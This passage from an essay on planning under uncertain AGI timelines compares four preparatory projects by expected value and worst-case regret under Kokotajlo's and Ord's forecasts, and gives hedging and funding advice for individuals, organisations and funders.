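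A project's *regret* is how far its score falls below the best score among the four projects for the same arrival date. If AI arrives after January 2037, for example, the exploratory plan scores 5 and the doctorate 12, so the plan's regret is 7.

| Project | Expected value, Kokotajlo | Expected value, Ord | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid briefings | 6.4 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Doctorate | 5.6 | 8.2 | 9 |
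| Field-building | 6.8 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Exploratory plan | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7 |

Switching from Kokotajlo's numbers to Ord's moves the exploratory plan from first to third, the doctorate from last to a close second, and the briefings from third to last. So the choice depends on timelines, even when two people both have wide distributions and agree on every score.

Field-building ranks first overall on Ord's numbers although it isn't the best project for any of the three periods, so someone who chose the best project for a single period would never pick it. This is a good reason to calculate with the whole distribution before settling on a working deadline, as Campos recommends for individuals.

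Under the November forecasts, the briefings may be best. If the chance of AGI arriving after January 2037 is 10%, the briefings are better than the exploratory plan once the chance of it arriving before January 2029 exceeds about 48%. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35–65% for arrival before 2028, so either option could be better.

The exploratory plan has the smallest worst-case regret, which might appeal to somebody who trusts no forecast. But worst-case regret doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. For this plan, the worst case is AGI arriving late, which Ord considers more likely than not and Kokotajlo gives a 24% chance.

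Changing a project can help more than switching to another. Suppose the field-builder concentrates on senior researchers who could start useful work in 2028, and this raises the score for early arrival from 2 to 5. Field-building then comes first on both sets of numbers, with 7.6 and 8.7, and its worst regret falls from 8 to 5.

### What individuals, organisations and funders should do

Individuals should usually choose the project with the highest expected value for them and put little weight on regret. One person's work is a tiny part of the field's, so if AGI arrives early, the field still has whatever other people prepared for that case. Personal fit can also affect a project's expected value more than the choice of forecast does. For example, a good recruiter who writes poorly shouldn't switch to writing briefings because of a new report from METR.

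One person should not split their time between projects when a half-finished project is worth little. A student who starts a doctorate in October 2027 but gives half of every week to briefings would take about 11 years to finish instead of 5.6. On the hypothetical forecaster's numbers, that lowers the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives from 41% to 26%. The student would do better to work on briefings for a year and then decide again, or to do the doctorate full-time. Hedging does make sense for individuals when it takes almost no extra effort, like publishing a chapter early, or when nobody else in their country or profession is preparing for a likely arrival date.

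Organisations can assign different staff to different dates, but they also have to stay in business. For example, a think tank with $6 million in reserve and no other income could operate until the end of 2029 if it spent $2 million a year from January 2027. If it doubled its spending because AI seemed close, the money would run out in mid-2028, and the forecaster gives an 81% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then. The extra spending could still be right if good work now would attract new donors. The think tank should decide in advance what evidence would make it cut back or move people between projects, because a director who has just hired six people for an early deadline will find it hard to admit that the deadline has moved.

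Funders have the best reasons to diversify. On Kokotajlo's numbers, a funder with two grants to make should give the first to the exploratory plan, and the second to field-building if another grant for the plan would achieve less than 91% as much as the first. On Ord's numbers, the grants should go to field-building and a doctorate unless a second field-building grant would achieve at least 98% as much as the first. Since second grants for the same purpose often achieve much less than these thresholds, spreading the money raises expected value as well as reducing regret.

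Funders should also consider what other donors are funding. If every other donor is paying for rapid briefings, a small fund that splits its grants evenly between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI will barely change the overall balance. If the best opportunities for briefings are already funded, it could do more good by paying only for doctorates and field-building, even if its own staff expect AGI by 2029. Forethought also sees an advantage in later funding, which is another reason for a fund to look further ahead than the people it supports.
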